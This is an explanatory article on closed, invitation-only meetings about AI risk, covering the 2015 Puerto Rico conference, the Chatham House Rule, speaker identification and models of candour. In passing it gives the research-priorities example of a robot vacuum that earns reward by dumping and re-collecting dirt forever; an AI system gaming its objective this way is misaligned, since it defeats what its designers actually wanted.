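# Invitation-only workshops and Chatham House Rule meetings on AI risk

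## What these meetings are and how they began

A closed meeting on AI risk is an invitation-only workshop, conference or dialogue whose proceedings are not public by default. AI risk is the prospect of serious harm from AI systems as they become more capable, through deliberate misuse or catastrophic accident. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder's account of one of its early donations in the field, defines it in much the same way. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

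A meeting's convenor is the person or body that sets its terms and guest list. Small non-profits, university centres, a learned society and national governments have all convened such meetings. Some convenors adopt the Chatham House Rule, a form of non-attribution under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else took part. Off-the-record meetings are stricter, because participants may not pass on what was said at all. Meetings often lead to a public text. This may be a consensus statement, which participants endorse by vote or signature, or a workshop report, which someone writes from the discussions, usually without naming speakers.

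Convenors say they keep these meetings private so that participants will speak candidly. An engineer may have doubts about her employer's plans that could get her into trouble if she voiced them publicly, and a professor may hold a forecast that he would not want to see in a newspaper. Scientists also have an older motive, which is to discuss unfinished work without losing control of it. Both motives were familiar in biology long before the first conference on AI risk, and people worried about AI turned to biology for a model.

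### The Asilomar precedent

In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape a laboratory and cause disease. Scientists had already agreed to suspend some of the experiments. The meeting ended the suspension and recommended safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health then made such rules a condition of funding.

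This story appeals to people concerned about AI because scientists saw a danger in their own field early and acted before anyone forced them to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that works on alignment, commissioned a study to find out whether the story was true, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains. The study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), found a close parallel in some respects. In both cases the threat was new, the predictions were speculative, and nobody could learn much by trial and error. A large difference was that leading molecular biologists, several of them future Nobel laureates, organised the response to recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, so anyone who wanted an Asilomar for AI would first have to get the leading AI researchers to attend.

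The organisers of Asilomar chose the guests, but journalists also attended. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the biochemist Paul Berg collected recommendations from his fellow organisers and the chairs of three working groups, drew up a list of about 150 scientists, and sent it back to the same people for comment. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 4 lawyers and 16 journalists. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, also gives the figure of 16 journalists. They made up about a tenth of the participants, and Grace notes that they both took part in the conference and reported on it. Berg thought their presence contributed a good deal to the meeting's success, because it kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists".

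Some people complained about the process at Asilomar even though reporters were in the room. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote and issue the recommendations as their own statement. Participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly backed the text, but some were unhappy to find that the organisers had edited it afterwards. Grace also relates a harsher charge from the author Henry Bourne, based on claims by two leading researchers in the field, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to speak their minds or vote as they believed. She takes this as a criticism of the organising committee, and her account does not blame the journalists.

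The June 1973 Gordon Conference where alarm about recombinant DNA took hold is a better precedent for closed AI meetings than Asilomar. Gordon Conferences are five-day scientific gatherings with stricter terms than the Chatham House Rule. Participants may not use anything they hear without the permission of the person who provided it, nobody may record the presentations, and no proceedings are published. During a session on the fourth day, one participant remarked that researchers could now join any DNA they liked, and the organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards. Those present agreed to write to the national academies, and a slim majority wanted to publicise the letter. Because many people had already left, the organisers then polled all the participants by post, and a slim majority again favoured publication in the journal *Science*. The warning that led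 to Asilomar became public because the participants chose to release it.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first large closed meeting on AI risk was "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute convened it, with help from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Institute was a non-profit then run by volunteers, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. According to CSER (2015), the meeting was paid for by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both organisations. The Institute's page lists Tallinn, CSER and the Institute itself as sources of money and organisational help.

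According to the Future of Life Institute's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and applied "Chatham House Rules" "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". They explained this as meaning that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. That is much closer to the Gordon Conference rule than to the actual Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat a statement without permission as long as the speaker stays anonymous.

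The organisers also kept the event quiet until it was over. The Institute's notice, *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January, six days after the guests went home. In the same week CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, described the event as a "private conference". The organisers invited no journalists to Puerto Rico and told none about it, whereas the Asilomar organisers had invited sixteen. It is unclear whether the Puerto Rico organisers had considered the comparison, though they knew the history well enough to hold their next conference, in 2017, at Asilomar.

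About 80 people came, according to *2015* (Conn, 2015), a review of the year for the Institute's newsletter. The caption to the group photograph lists 79. The attendees included all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier; Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google; Google's general counsel, Kent Walker; the presidents of two of the main scientific bodies in AI, Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi; and Elon Musk. Economists and lawyers also came, as did most of the small group already working on AI risk, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

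An eleven-member scientific organising committee had invited the participants, and many of its members were established figures in AI. They included Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Rossi, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Horvitz and Bart Selman had already chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008–09.

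The programme ran from Saturday morning to Monday lunchtime. It opened with four review talks, on law, economics, the route to human-level AI, and the long-term future. Four working sessions of three hours followed, each with a few talks of about twenty minutes and then a panel:

- Saturday afternoon dealt with the economy, and in particular with how to gain from AI without wrecking the labour market.
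- Sunday morning asked whether anyone would build human-level AI, and if so when and by what method. The organisers told speakers to leave questions about machine goals and ethics for later in the day.
- Sunday afternoon had the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.
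- Monday morning turned to law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars and the control of military systems.

After lunch on Saturday and Sunday, the guests had more than two hours for what was listed in the programme as "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", then fifteen minutes to report back. Much of the candid talk presumably happened in those sessions, and there is no public record of it.

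### What came out

Much else became public within weeks. The Institute's programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks. The four without slides include those of Hassabis and Musk, who may not have used any. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists the participants, with biographies. Outsiders could therefore learn who had been in San Juan and roughly what most of the speakers had presented, but not how anyone had replied.

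Tegmark's *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) shows how non-attribution affected reports of the discussions. Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers at the conference saw a greater than 50% chance that machines would match humans at all cognitive tasks within our lifetime. The claim was striking in 2015, but readers could not check it, because Tegmark gave no names or count and did not explain how the researchers were asked.

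The conference's best-known product was an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It says that AI is progressing steadily and that its effects on society will probably grow, and it calls research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" important and timely, recommending more of it. It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Tegmark complained that the media had nonetheless called the letter "apocalyptic" within a day. Such coverage may help explain why he and his colleagues had not wanted reporters at the conference.

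The letter came with a longer document that lists research questions. In it Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divide the field into short-term and long-term work. The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and four technical problems:

1. Verification is proving that a system meets its formal specification.
2. Validity is making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still behave badly. The document's example is a robot vacuum cleaner with the task of picking up as much dirt as possible. It can succeed by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again, for ever.
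3. Security is keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
4. Control is keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

The long-term part returns to these themes for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It argues that research is worthwhile even if the chance of such systems is modest, just as it is worth insuring a house against fire.

On 15 January the Institute announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conn writes that Musk had already told the guests at the end of the conference. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk gave as his reason that "all these leading AI researchers" were saying that safety mattered, and that he agreed with them.

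The Institute set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July the Institute named 37 winning teams, who shared about $7 million. One award, of £1 million, went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Many of the other winners had also been in San Juan. Open Philanthropy's account mentions projects under Russell, Dietterich, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans, Katja Grace and Heather Roff, all of whom are in the conference photograph. The overlap may be innocent, since the competition was open to applicants worldwide and few people anywhere had a record in the subject in early 2015. But the donor, several future recipients and a member of Open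 Philanthropy's staff had all attended a closed meeting that the public learned of only afterwards.

### What the conference changed

Participants remember Puerto Rico as a turning point. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), a first-person account by one of them, describes arriving ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, and finding "a rapidly-formed consensus" instead. Conn similarly reports that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone had signed the letter by the end.

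These accounts warrant some skepticism, because MIRI published its post just before a fundraising drive and Conn was writing for the organizer's own newsletter. More seriously, much of what the conference supposedly produced existed before it began.

If nearly everyone had signed the letter by the end of the conference, there was a text to sign by then. The Future of Humanity Institute credits the first drafts of the letter and the priorities document to Russell, Tegmark and its own researcher Daniel Dewey. In an entry that the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) posted later that year, one guest describes the letter as "circulated at the conference". Neither page gives the date of the first draft, but those three evidently did the writing and the other guests mainly read it.

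Conn presents the priorities document as the key product of the conference, and CSER likewise wrote that the conference "resulted in" it. But the surviving version is dated 23 January, so its authors were still revising it after the conference had ended. They thank 17 people by name for feedback, 15 of whom appear in the conference photograph, so people at the meeting, or in the circle around it, clearly contributed to the text.

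Even so, the document's outline seems to predate the discussions. The programme has a session on "Optimizing the economic impact of AI", and the document has a section with almost the same title. The programme also contains a joke that if self-driving cars halved road deaths in the United States, their makers would receive thousands of lawsuits and no thank-you notes. The document repeats the joke with slightly different figures. Some of the technical content was certainly ready in advance. Soares says in *Grants and fundraisers*, a note on taking over as head of MIRI, that his institute compiled its research agenda in preparation for Puerto Rico and that the priorities document cites it extensively.

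The guest list is evidence against the idea that the San Juan meeting created the consensus. Russell, Rossi, Selman, Norvig and the founders of DeepMind were all prominent signatories, but they had also sat on the organising committee, so they already thought the subject worth discussing. Researchers could also sign without attending. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, perhaps the three most eminent figures in neural networks, signed the letter, and none of them is in the photograph. Nobody appears to have surveyed the guests before and after the meeting, so it is unclear how many changed their minds. The letter's requests were also modest enough that a sceptic could have signed it sincerely.

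The grant money is the most plausible effect of the conference. Musk took part, pledged the sum within days, and gave the researchers' public support as his reason. He already advised CSER and might have given something without the conference, but it is hard to believe that he would have given that amount to that recipient in that month.

The Puerto Rico meeting seems to have done more to recruit support for ideas than to generate them. A few people arrived with drafts and left with comments, signatures from the heads of the field, and a donor. Open Philanthropy was right to be impressed by how quickly the Institute achieved this. But it is weaker evidence for the organisers' stated reason for closing the meeting, because the drafting needed no confidentiality and the signatures were meant to be public. If confidentiality helped, it was in the panels and on the beach, where sceptics could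 hear the case and answer it without being quoted in the press.

### Later meetings

In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, an article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, Anthony Aguirre, who helped to organise the conference, recalled its mood as positive and collegial. He said that "giant companies competing with one another" were missing in 2015. Later organisers have had to deal with commercial rivals, and from 2023 also with governments and scientists from rival states. The table lists some of the main meetings from 2009 to July 2025.

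| Date | Place | Convenor | Terms | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | Asilomar, California | AAAI | Invited panel | Interim report by the chairs |
| 2–5 January 2015 | San Juan, Puerto Rico | Future of Life Institute | No press; "Chatham House Rules" | Open letter, research priorities, slides, participant list |
| January 2017 | Asilomar, California | Future of Life Institute | Invitation only | Asilomar principles; videos |
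| February 2017 | Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and partners | Chatham House Rule | Report on malicious uses of AI (2018) |
| January 2019 | Puerto Rico | Future of Life Institute | Invitation only | Talks |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, England | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invitation only | Joint statement |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | UK government | Invitation only | Declaration by governments |
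| March 2024 | Beijing | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invitation only | Statement on "red lines" |
| September 2024 | Venice | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invitation only | Joint statement |
| April 2025 | Singapore | Singapore government and partners | Invitation only | Singapore Consensus on research priorities |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invitation only | Joint statement |

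## The Chatham House Rule and the other terms in use

The Chatham House Rule is named after the London headquarters of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a think tank that grew out of the 1919 Paris Peace Conference. According to Chatham House's *Our history*, the Institute formally adopted the Rule in 1927. It revised the wording in 1992 and 2002. There is only one Rule, and the Institute discourages the plural "Chatham House Rules", which many people use, including the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference.

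The current version is a single sentence. According to Chatham House, when a meeting "or part thereof" is held under the Rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the name or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. People tend to remember that the Rule covers speakers and forget that it also covers guests who said nothing. The words "or part thereof" allow convenors to put some sessions on the record and keep others under the Rule. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a 2026 discussion in Ottawa where Yoshua Bengio made his opening remarks openly by video call and the Rule applied to the conversation that followed.

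An older version of the Rule, which Chatham House (2001) posted on its website, also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at a meeting of the Institute. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from an Estonian defence think tank, has the same condition, worded so that any organisation can use it. The condition remained after the 1992 revision but is missing from the current text, so the Institute presumably dropped it in 2002.

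This change makes a large difference to what can be published about meetings on AI. Under the older wording, a guest could write that some AI researchers expected a disaster, but could not add that they had said so at a workshop in Oxford. Strictly speaking, nobody could have published a workshop report, since it would identify the meeting its contents came from. BetaKit could not have reported that the remarks it quoted came from an event at the British High Commission. Because the older text is still in circulation, guests who are sure they know the Rule may disagree about whether they can name the meeting.

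### What a meeting can withhold

A convenor can try to keep four things from outsiders: who made a remark, who attended, what people said, and that the meeting took place. The terms in common use protect different combinations of these.

| Term | Who said it | Who attended | What people said | That the meeting took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Release with the speaker's consent | Withheld until the speaker agrees | Open, unless the convenor promises otherwise | Withheld until the speaker agrees | Open |
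| Chatham House Rule | Withheld | Withheld | Free to use | Open (under the older wording, guests could not name the meeting as their source) |
| Off the record | Withheld | Depends on the convenor | Withheld | Depends on the convenor |
| Signed nondisclosure agreement | Withheld if the contract covers it | Withheld if the contract covers it | Withheld if the contract covers it | Withheld if the contract covers it |

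The terms in the middle rows of the table are strict about different things, so the table does not get steadily stricter towards the bottom. The Rule is stricter about attendance than a promise to release statements only with consent, but much looser about content. For example, it gives no protection to dangerous technical detail, because everyone in the room is free to repeat it.

"Off the record" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines it as meaning that the information "cannot be used for publication", which, read literally, would allow a guest to repeat everything to a colleague. In its stricter sense, the term forbids guests to pass on what they heard in any form, and a convenor who wants that needs to say so explicitly. A nondisclosure agreement avoids the problem because it is a contract and covers whatever the parties wrote into it.

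Chatham House holds most of its meetings on the record and says it uses the Rule for only a small proportion of its events. It recommends the Rule when people might hold back out of loyalty to an employer, party or government. But in parts of academia and civil society the Rule has become the default, as Albert complains in a blog post about technology policy events.

### What AI meetings have promised

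Organisers of AI meetings often say they are using the Chatham House Rule but apply different terms. The Rule lets participants repeat what was said, but not reveal who said it or who attended. The terms in the Future of Life Institute's notice of the Puerto Rico conference were nearly the opposite. The organisers promised to release statements only with permission, but they linked to a list of participants.

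The Future of Life Institute used a different term, "the FrieNDA", for the sequel at Asilomar in January 2017. The word is a pun on "friend" and "NDA" (nondisclosure agreement), and it suggests a promise based on trust, without a contract. Conn (2017) writes in *Beneficial AI 2017* that the organisers were honouring the FrieNDA and would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, though they expected to post almost everything. They also published a group photograph with the guests' names and a list of 16 people who had missed the photograph, including Elon Musk, Larry Page of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

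The organisers of the 2017 conference at least described their terms accurately, but a commenter on a forum post about the Rule later cited the Institute's Beneficial AI workshop as an example of a meeting that used it.

The February 2017 workshop in Oxford on malicious uses of AI adopted the Rule, but its report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists the participants and their affiliations. They may all have agreed to this. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which covers a survey and workshop on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks), is more explicit about consent. It names only the participants who had given permission, and notes that 18 respondents had not.

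At the other extreme, the organisers of *AI Insiders*, an evening on government and AI for 150 guests in San Francisco, planned for November 2025, advertised that it would be "filmed & photographed under Chatham House Rule". It is unclear how they meant to reconcile filming with the Rule.

Ignorance of the Rule seems to explain most of this. *On the Chatham House Rule* (Garrabrant, 2018) reports that many people he asked at events under the Rule did not know that it covered attendance. Garrabrant admits that he has broken this part of it many times himself. He once forwarded his wife an email about the arrangements for a meeting so that she would know where he was and what to pack for him. The email showed every participant's address. A linked document mentioned the Rule without explaining it, and he did not yet know that he was supposed to keep the names secret.

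He suggests making attendance public unless a guest asks for secrecy, and expects at most a couple of guests at any event to ask. The 18 people missing from the 2023 list are weak evidence that he was too optimistic. For that list, anyone who didn't reply was counted as refusing, so some of the 18 may just not have bothered to reply.

The speakers in Puerto Rico received more protection for their words than the Rule would have given them. The mislabelling could have harmed only a guest who knew the Rule well and relied on it to keep her attendance private, such as an official whose department would not have wanted the public to know she was there. There is no sign that any guest was in this position in 2015.

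### How a remark can identify its speaker

Chatham House's guidance, reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's conference handout *Chatham House Rule* (2024), is that participants should do nothing to identify, "either explicitly or implicitly", who said what. Leaving out names avoids explicit identification, but implicit identification is harder to avoid because the content of a remark may point to the person who made it.

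Suppose 40 people attend a workshop, and 4 of them work for the same frontier developer. Afterwards, one guest tells a friend that someone at the workshop said this developer cut short its safety tests to meet a launch date. The guest doesn't name the speaker, but only an insider could have known about the tests, so the friend can narrow the candidates from 40 to 4. If only one of the four works on safety tests, the friend has found the speaker.

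The friend could do this only by knowing who was at the workshop. Without the guest list, the friend would have to consider everyone at the company who might have gone. If that is 200 people, 20 of whom work on safety tests, the same two clues narrow the field to 20 people instead of 1. Garrabrant thinks secrecy about attendance does harm, because people who find it impossible to keep stop taking the rest of the Rule seriously. He may be right about how people behave, but the example shows that this secrecy also makes it harder to work out who said what. A convenor who publishes the guest list should therefore be stricter about releasing remarks, as the Future of Life Institute was when it published its guest lists in 2015 and 2017.

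Some people can identify a speaker without the list. The developer in the example knows which four employees it sent and what each works on, and a manager may recognise a speaker's favourite phrase. The Rule therefore protects speakers better from strangers than from their own employer, whom they often have most reason to fear.

Very small clues can be enough to identify a speaker. Garrabrant once mentioned after a meeting that "someone" had given a talk on a certain topic. The person he was talking to had seen the talk and knew at once who the speaker was.

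A careful guest can describe the speaker in general terms. If 15 of the 40 guests work in industry, "a participant from industry" could be any of 15 people, as long as the remark doesn't reveal the company. Albert points out that this works only if enough people in the room share that background. A vague description also makes the remark less useful to readers, who would want to know whether a plea for more trust in corporations came from a company's lobbyist or from a consumer group.

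### Hard cases

Read literally, the Rule forbids a guest to reveal who made a remark even if she made it herself. This can hardly be its purpose, and she can still publish the same opinion the next day without mentioning the meeting. Saying that she expressed it at the meeting is more delicate, because it can expose other people. If three of the four employees in the example publicly deny having made the remark about safety tests, they identify the fourth. So a guest can give up her own anonymity without hurting anyone only if doing so does not leave a colleague as the last candidate.

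Albert makes the opposite complaint, that the Rule denies credit to people who want it. If a guest's idea ends up in a report, nobody outside the room will learn that it was hers. This matters little to a corporate employee who could not have spoken publicly anyway, but more to an independent researcher trying to build a reputation. Albert suggests that convenors ask participants whether they would prefer anonymity, credit or payment. Garrabrant raises the idea of setting aside time at the end of a meeting for guests to waive the Rule for their own remarks.

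The Rule also allows an employee to brief her manager afterwards, provided she leaves out who spoke and who attended. Some convenors regard this as a benefit. *Chatham House Rule*, a page from the American research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), mentions that participants have used such meetings to find out where other organisations stand and to adjust their own strategies. But the manager will probably first ask which company a remark came from, and naming it would break the Rule. Speakers from frontier developers should assume that their competitors will hear the substance of what they say and act on it.

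This freedom can be worth money. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, gave a speech under the Rule to an audience that included hedge funds. The bank released the text only hours later, and the speech moved currency, bond and share prices. A guest who traded before the release would have complied with the Rule, though regulators might have objected.

A convenor who wants to limit what employers learn needs a different term. In the Broadband Internet Technical Advisory Group, engineers from different companies write joint reports on how the internet works. The group treats everything participants disclose in its working groups as confidential. Participants may share it with colleagues only if those colleagues also agree to keep it confidential.

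Guests may also post on social media under the Rule. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, advises speakers to tell their audience that they may do this, provided the posts convey only what people said and do not identify anyone. A post at 11.10 about a talk that began at 11.00 identifies the speaker to anyone who has the programme. Waiting until the evening avoids this, but a guest who posts under his own name still reveals that he attended.

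Automatic transcription is harder to fit under the Rule, which was worded when few people could produce a full transcript of a meeting without hiring someone. Many AI notetakers label each line with the speaker's name, creating a complete record of who said what, which is the information the Rule protects. It is unclear whether storing such a record on a company's server counts as revealing it. But the law firm Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns that the terms of service may give providers and other vendors access to transcripts. It recommends restricting recording and transcription in particularly sensitive discussions, and switching off automatic sharing.

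Harvard University's *AI Assistant Guidelines* add that a provider may keep the content indefinitely, that a court case may expose the transcript, and that the tools sometimes record people without their knowledge. The guidelines also note that summaries can miss sarcasm and irony. This is a danger in a closed meeting, where a guest may argue for a position he does not hold to test it.

RFF offers a workable compromise. It records confidential meetings only to help with its notes. The notes leave out names and affiliations, whether a person or an AI system takes them, and RFF shares them only with participants who ask. This still depends on the convenor's discipline, since listeners can identify people by their voices in a recording. The policy also doesn't cover guests who run a notetaker on their own phones, which a convenor would have to forbid separately.

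### Enforcement

The Rule is not legally binding. Chatham House can discipline its own members, but many organisations that use the Rule have no sanctions. Chatham House conceded in 2001 that in those cases the Rule depends on people regarding it as "morally binding".

Chatham House (2024) warned that a member or guest who broke the Rule at one of its own events could be excluded from future activities. Under the current code, at least two senior managers review a complaint, normally within two weeks. They can settle it with an apology or a warning letter, or in serious cases ask the chief executive to end the person's membership. A former member has 21 working days to appeal. Guests who are not members may no longer be welcome. The convenor of an AI workshop held elsewhere cannot rely on this procedure, because Chatham House accepts no responsibility for breaches at events it does not host.

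A small non-profit that runs a conference every two years has no membership to revoke, so its only real penalty is not inviting the offender to the next one. Gordon Conferences work similarly. A participant who sees someone break the confidentiality policy can tell the chair, who may decide not to invite the offender again.

In AI safety this penalty could be heavy, since the same people organise many of the meetings and a guest who offended them could lose invitations to several. At least five of the seven members of the scientific organising committee for Asilomar in 2017 had also sat on the committee for Puerto Rico.

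A convenor can exclude only someone who has been caught. If a newspaper attributes a remark to a researcher who was at the meeting, the convenor knows that a guest talked but has no easy way of finding out which one. Exclusion therefore falls mainly on people who break the Rule openly or by accident, and it does not deter someone who is about to leave the field. With a signed nondisclosure agreement, the convenor can sue but must still prove who talked.

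In practice, then, it is mostly up to the convenor to make sure that participants understand the Rule before anyone speaks. Chatham House advises convenors not to assume that everyone understands it, and to put the agreement in writing and either read the Rule out in full or send it to every participant in advance. Garrabrant thinks that three minutes at the start of each event would be enough, but comments on his post suggest that this is too optimistic. One commenter wrote that many guests disregard the Rule and that others, especially those who arrive late, never hear that it applies. Another, who had kept the names of a meeting's participants secret afterwards, found that people reliably thought this unreasonable and often responded, "Oh, come on".

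## Does non-attribution make people more candid?

Convenors put up with weak enforcement and confusion about the terms because they expect candour in return. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts on AI hold opinions that they do not voice in public.
2. They keep quiet because they fear how people outside the meeting would react.
3. The Chatham House Rule stops those outsiders from learning who said what.
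4. So experts at a meeting under the Rule will say what they believe.

Few people who have worked for a large organisation will doubt that experts hold back some of their views when they can be quoted by name. The Chatham House Rule mostly keeps outsiders from learning who said what, although they can sometimes work it out. It is much less certain that experts mainly fear outsiders. They may be just as afraid of the other people at the table, who will know who said what regardless of the convenor's terms.

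### When it pays to speak

A simple condition helps to separate the two fears. Let b be what a speaker gains by voicing an opinion, such as the chance of persuading someone. Let c_out be what it costs her if outsiders learn that she said it, and p_out the probability that they do. Let c_in be the cost that people in the room can impose on her. They hear her for certain, so this cost has no probability attached. She speaks if

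b > p_out · c_out + c_in

Suppose b is 5, c_out is 8 and c_in is 1. At an open meeting, where p_out is 0.9, her expected cost is 0.9 × 8 + 1 = 8.2, so she keeps quiet. If the Rule cuts p_out to 0.1, her expected cost falls to 1.8 and she speaks. But if c_in is 6, her expected cost under the Rule is 6.8 and she keeps quiet. Even if the Rule cut p_out to 0, her cost of 6 would exceed her gain of 5.

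Under the same condition, if c_out is 8 and the Rule cuts p_out from 0.9 to 0.1, it changes the behaviour only of people for whom b minus c_in lies between 0.8 and 7.2. Anyone above that range would say the same thing without the Rule, and anyone below it would stay silent even with it. So a convenor who remembers some very frank guests cannot assume that the Rule made them frank.

These numbers are invented, but the kinds of people they describe are common at meetings on AI risk. An engineer who is the only guest from her company has most to fear from her managers, who aren't in the room. The Rule helps her unless they guess that a remark was hers, but it can't protect her from a manager who is there to hear it.

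Researchers who depend on grants have the same difficulty when funders attend. In San Juan, several guests later won grants from funders who were in the room. A guest who hoped for funding and thought some of the proposed research useless had a reason to keep quiet about it, whether or not journalists were present. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but there would be none even if someone had.

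The Rule also does not stop competitors from using what they hear, and a company may care more about a fact getting out than about who disclosed it.

The Rule can also lower b, because nobody may publicly credit the speaker. For an independent researcher, b might be 5, with 4 of that coming from outsiders' credit, and c_out and c_in might both be 1. In public, her gain of 5 would exceed her cost of 1.9. Under the Rule, her gain would fall to about 1 and her cost to 1.1, so she would save the idea for a paper. Albert's complaint about lost credit is therefore also a reason to expect some guests to be less candid.

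### What economists' models predict

Economists have studied committees whose members want to look competent to outsiders, a motive they call "career concerns". *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) summarises a model that Andrea Prat published in 2005, in which an expert's employer always benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's action but may suffer from seeing the action itself. An expert who knows that others are watching may ignore her own information and do what people expect an able expert to do.

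A simplified example shows why. A company asks an adviser whether its new AI model is safe to release, and everyone initially thinks there is a 70% chance that it is. Half of all advisers are experts, whose tests always give the right answer. The other half's tests are no better than a coin toss. The adviser does not know which kind she is. Her tests indicate that the model is unsafe, which raises the probability that it is from 30% to about 56%, so the honest report is "unsafe".

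An outsider who takes her report at face value and never learns the truth will still judge her by it. Experts report "unsafe" only 30% of the time and coin-tossers half the time, so reporting "unsafe" lowers the probability that she is an expert from 50% to 37.5%, while reporting "safe" raises it to 58%. An adviser who cares enough about her reputation will therefore say "safe" whatever she found, and the company loses the one piece of evidence it paid for.

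This matters for AI risk because the consequences take so long to arrive. A forecaster who predicted in 2015 that AI would cause a disaster in the 2040s could expect to wait decades for proof that she was right. Until then, people would judge her by how odd the prediction sounded.

Publicity can also push people to disagree more. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, describes a 2007 model by Gilat Levy in which committee members know how able they are and transparency leads them to contradict expectations more often. Whether people conform or exaggerate depends largely on how well they know their own ability. So a public debate on AI may include both timid people who repeat the accepted opinion and confident people who overstate their disagreement with it. Non-attribution might make a meeting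 more candid by encouraging the timid to say what they think and the confident to exaggerate less.

Secrecy can also do harm in these models. Swank and colleagues describe a committee of three who must decide whether to change a policy. Smart members always judge correctly, the others guess, and no member knows which kind he is. A change is worthwhile only if all three favour it. The public sees the decision but does not hear the discussion. When the committee makes a change, the public infers that the members agreed, which is a sign of competence. If half of all members are smart, the formulas imply that the public's estimate that a given member is smart rises to 64% after a change and falls to 46% after a decision to leave things alone. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes vote for a change that only two of them think justified. They speak candidly to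 one another in private, then mislead the public by presenting a united front.

Publicity may also make people work harder. Hansen and colleagues take this argument from a model by Bengt Holmström, in which people put in more effort when others can observe the results more precisely. If one counts only the next period and ignores discounting, the reward for effort is proportional to h/(H + h), where h is how precisely the public observes someone's work and H is how certain the public already is about her ability. If more openness doubles h from 1 to 2, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for a newcomer with an H of 1, and from 0.10 to 0.18 for a veteran with an H of 9. Openness should therefore affect newcomers more, and it should make them prepare better. In models of conformity, newcomers also react more, because they have more of a reputation still to make, but they react by saying less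 of what they think.

### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

An accident at the US Federal Reserve let economists test these predictions. The Fed's policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has 19 members: 7 governors based in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes.

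In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members of its Open Market Committee discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts of their meetings all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned a congressional committee that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

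Before the discovery, members assumed their individual statements would stay off the public record, a protection similar to the Chatham House Rule. Afterwards, they knew that anyone could eventually read every word under the speaker's name. Because the change came from outside and surprised most of them, differences in how they talked before and after it are unusually good evidence of how attribution affects candor.

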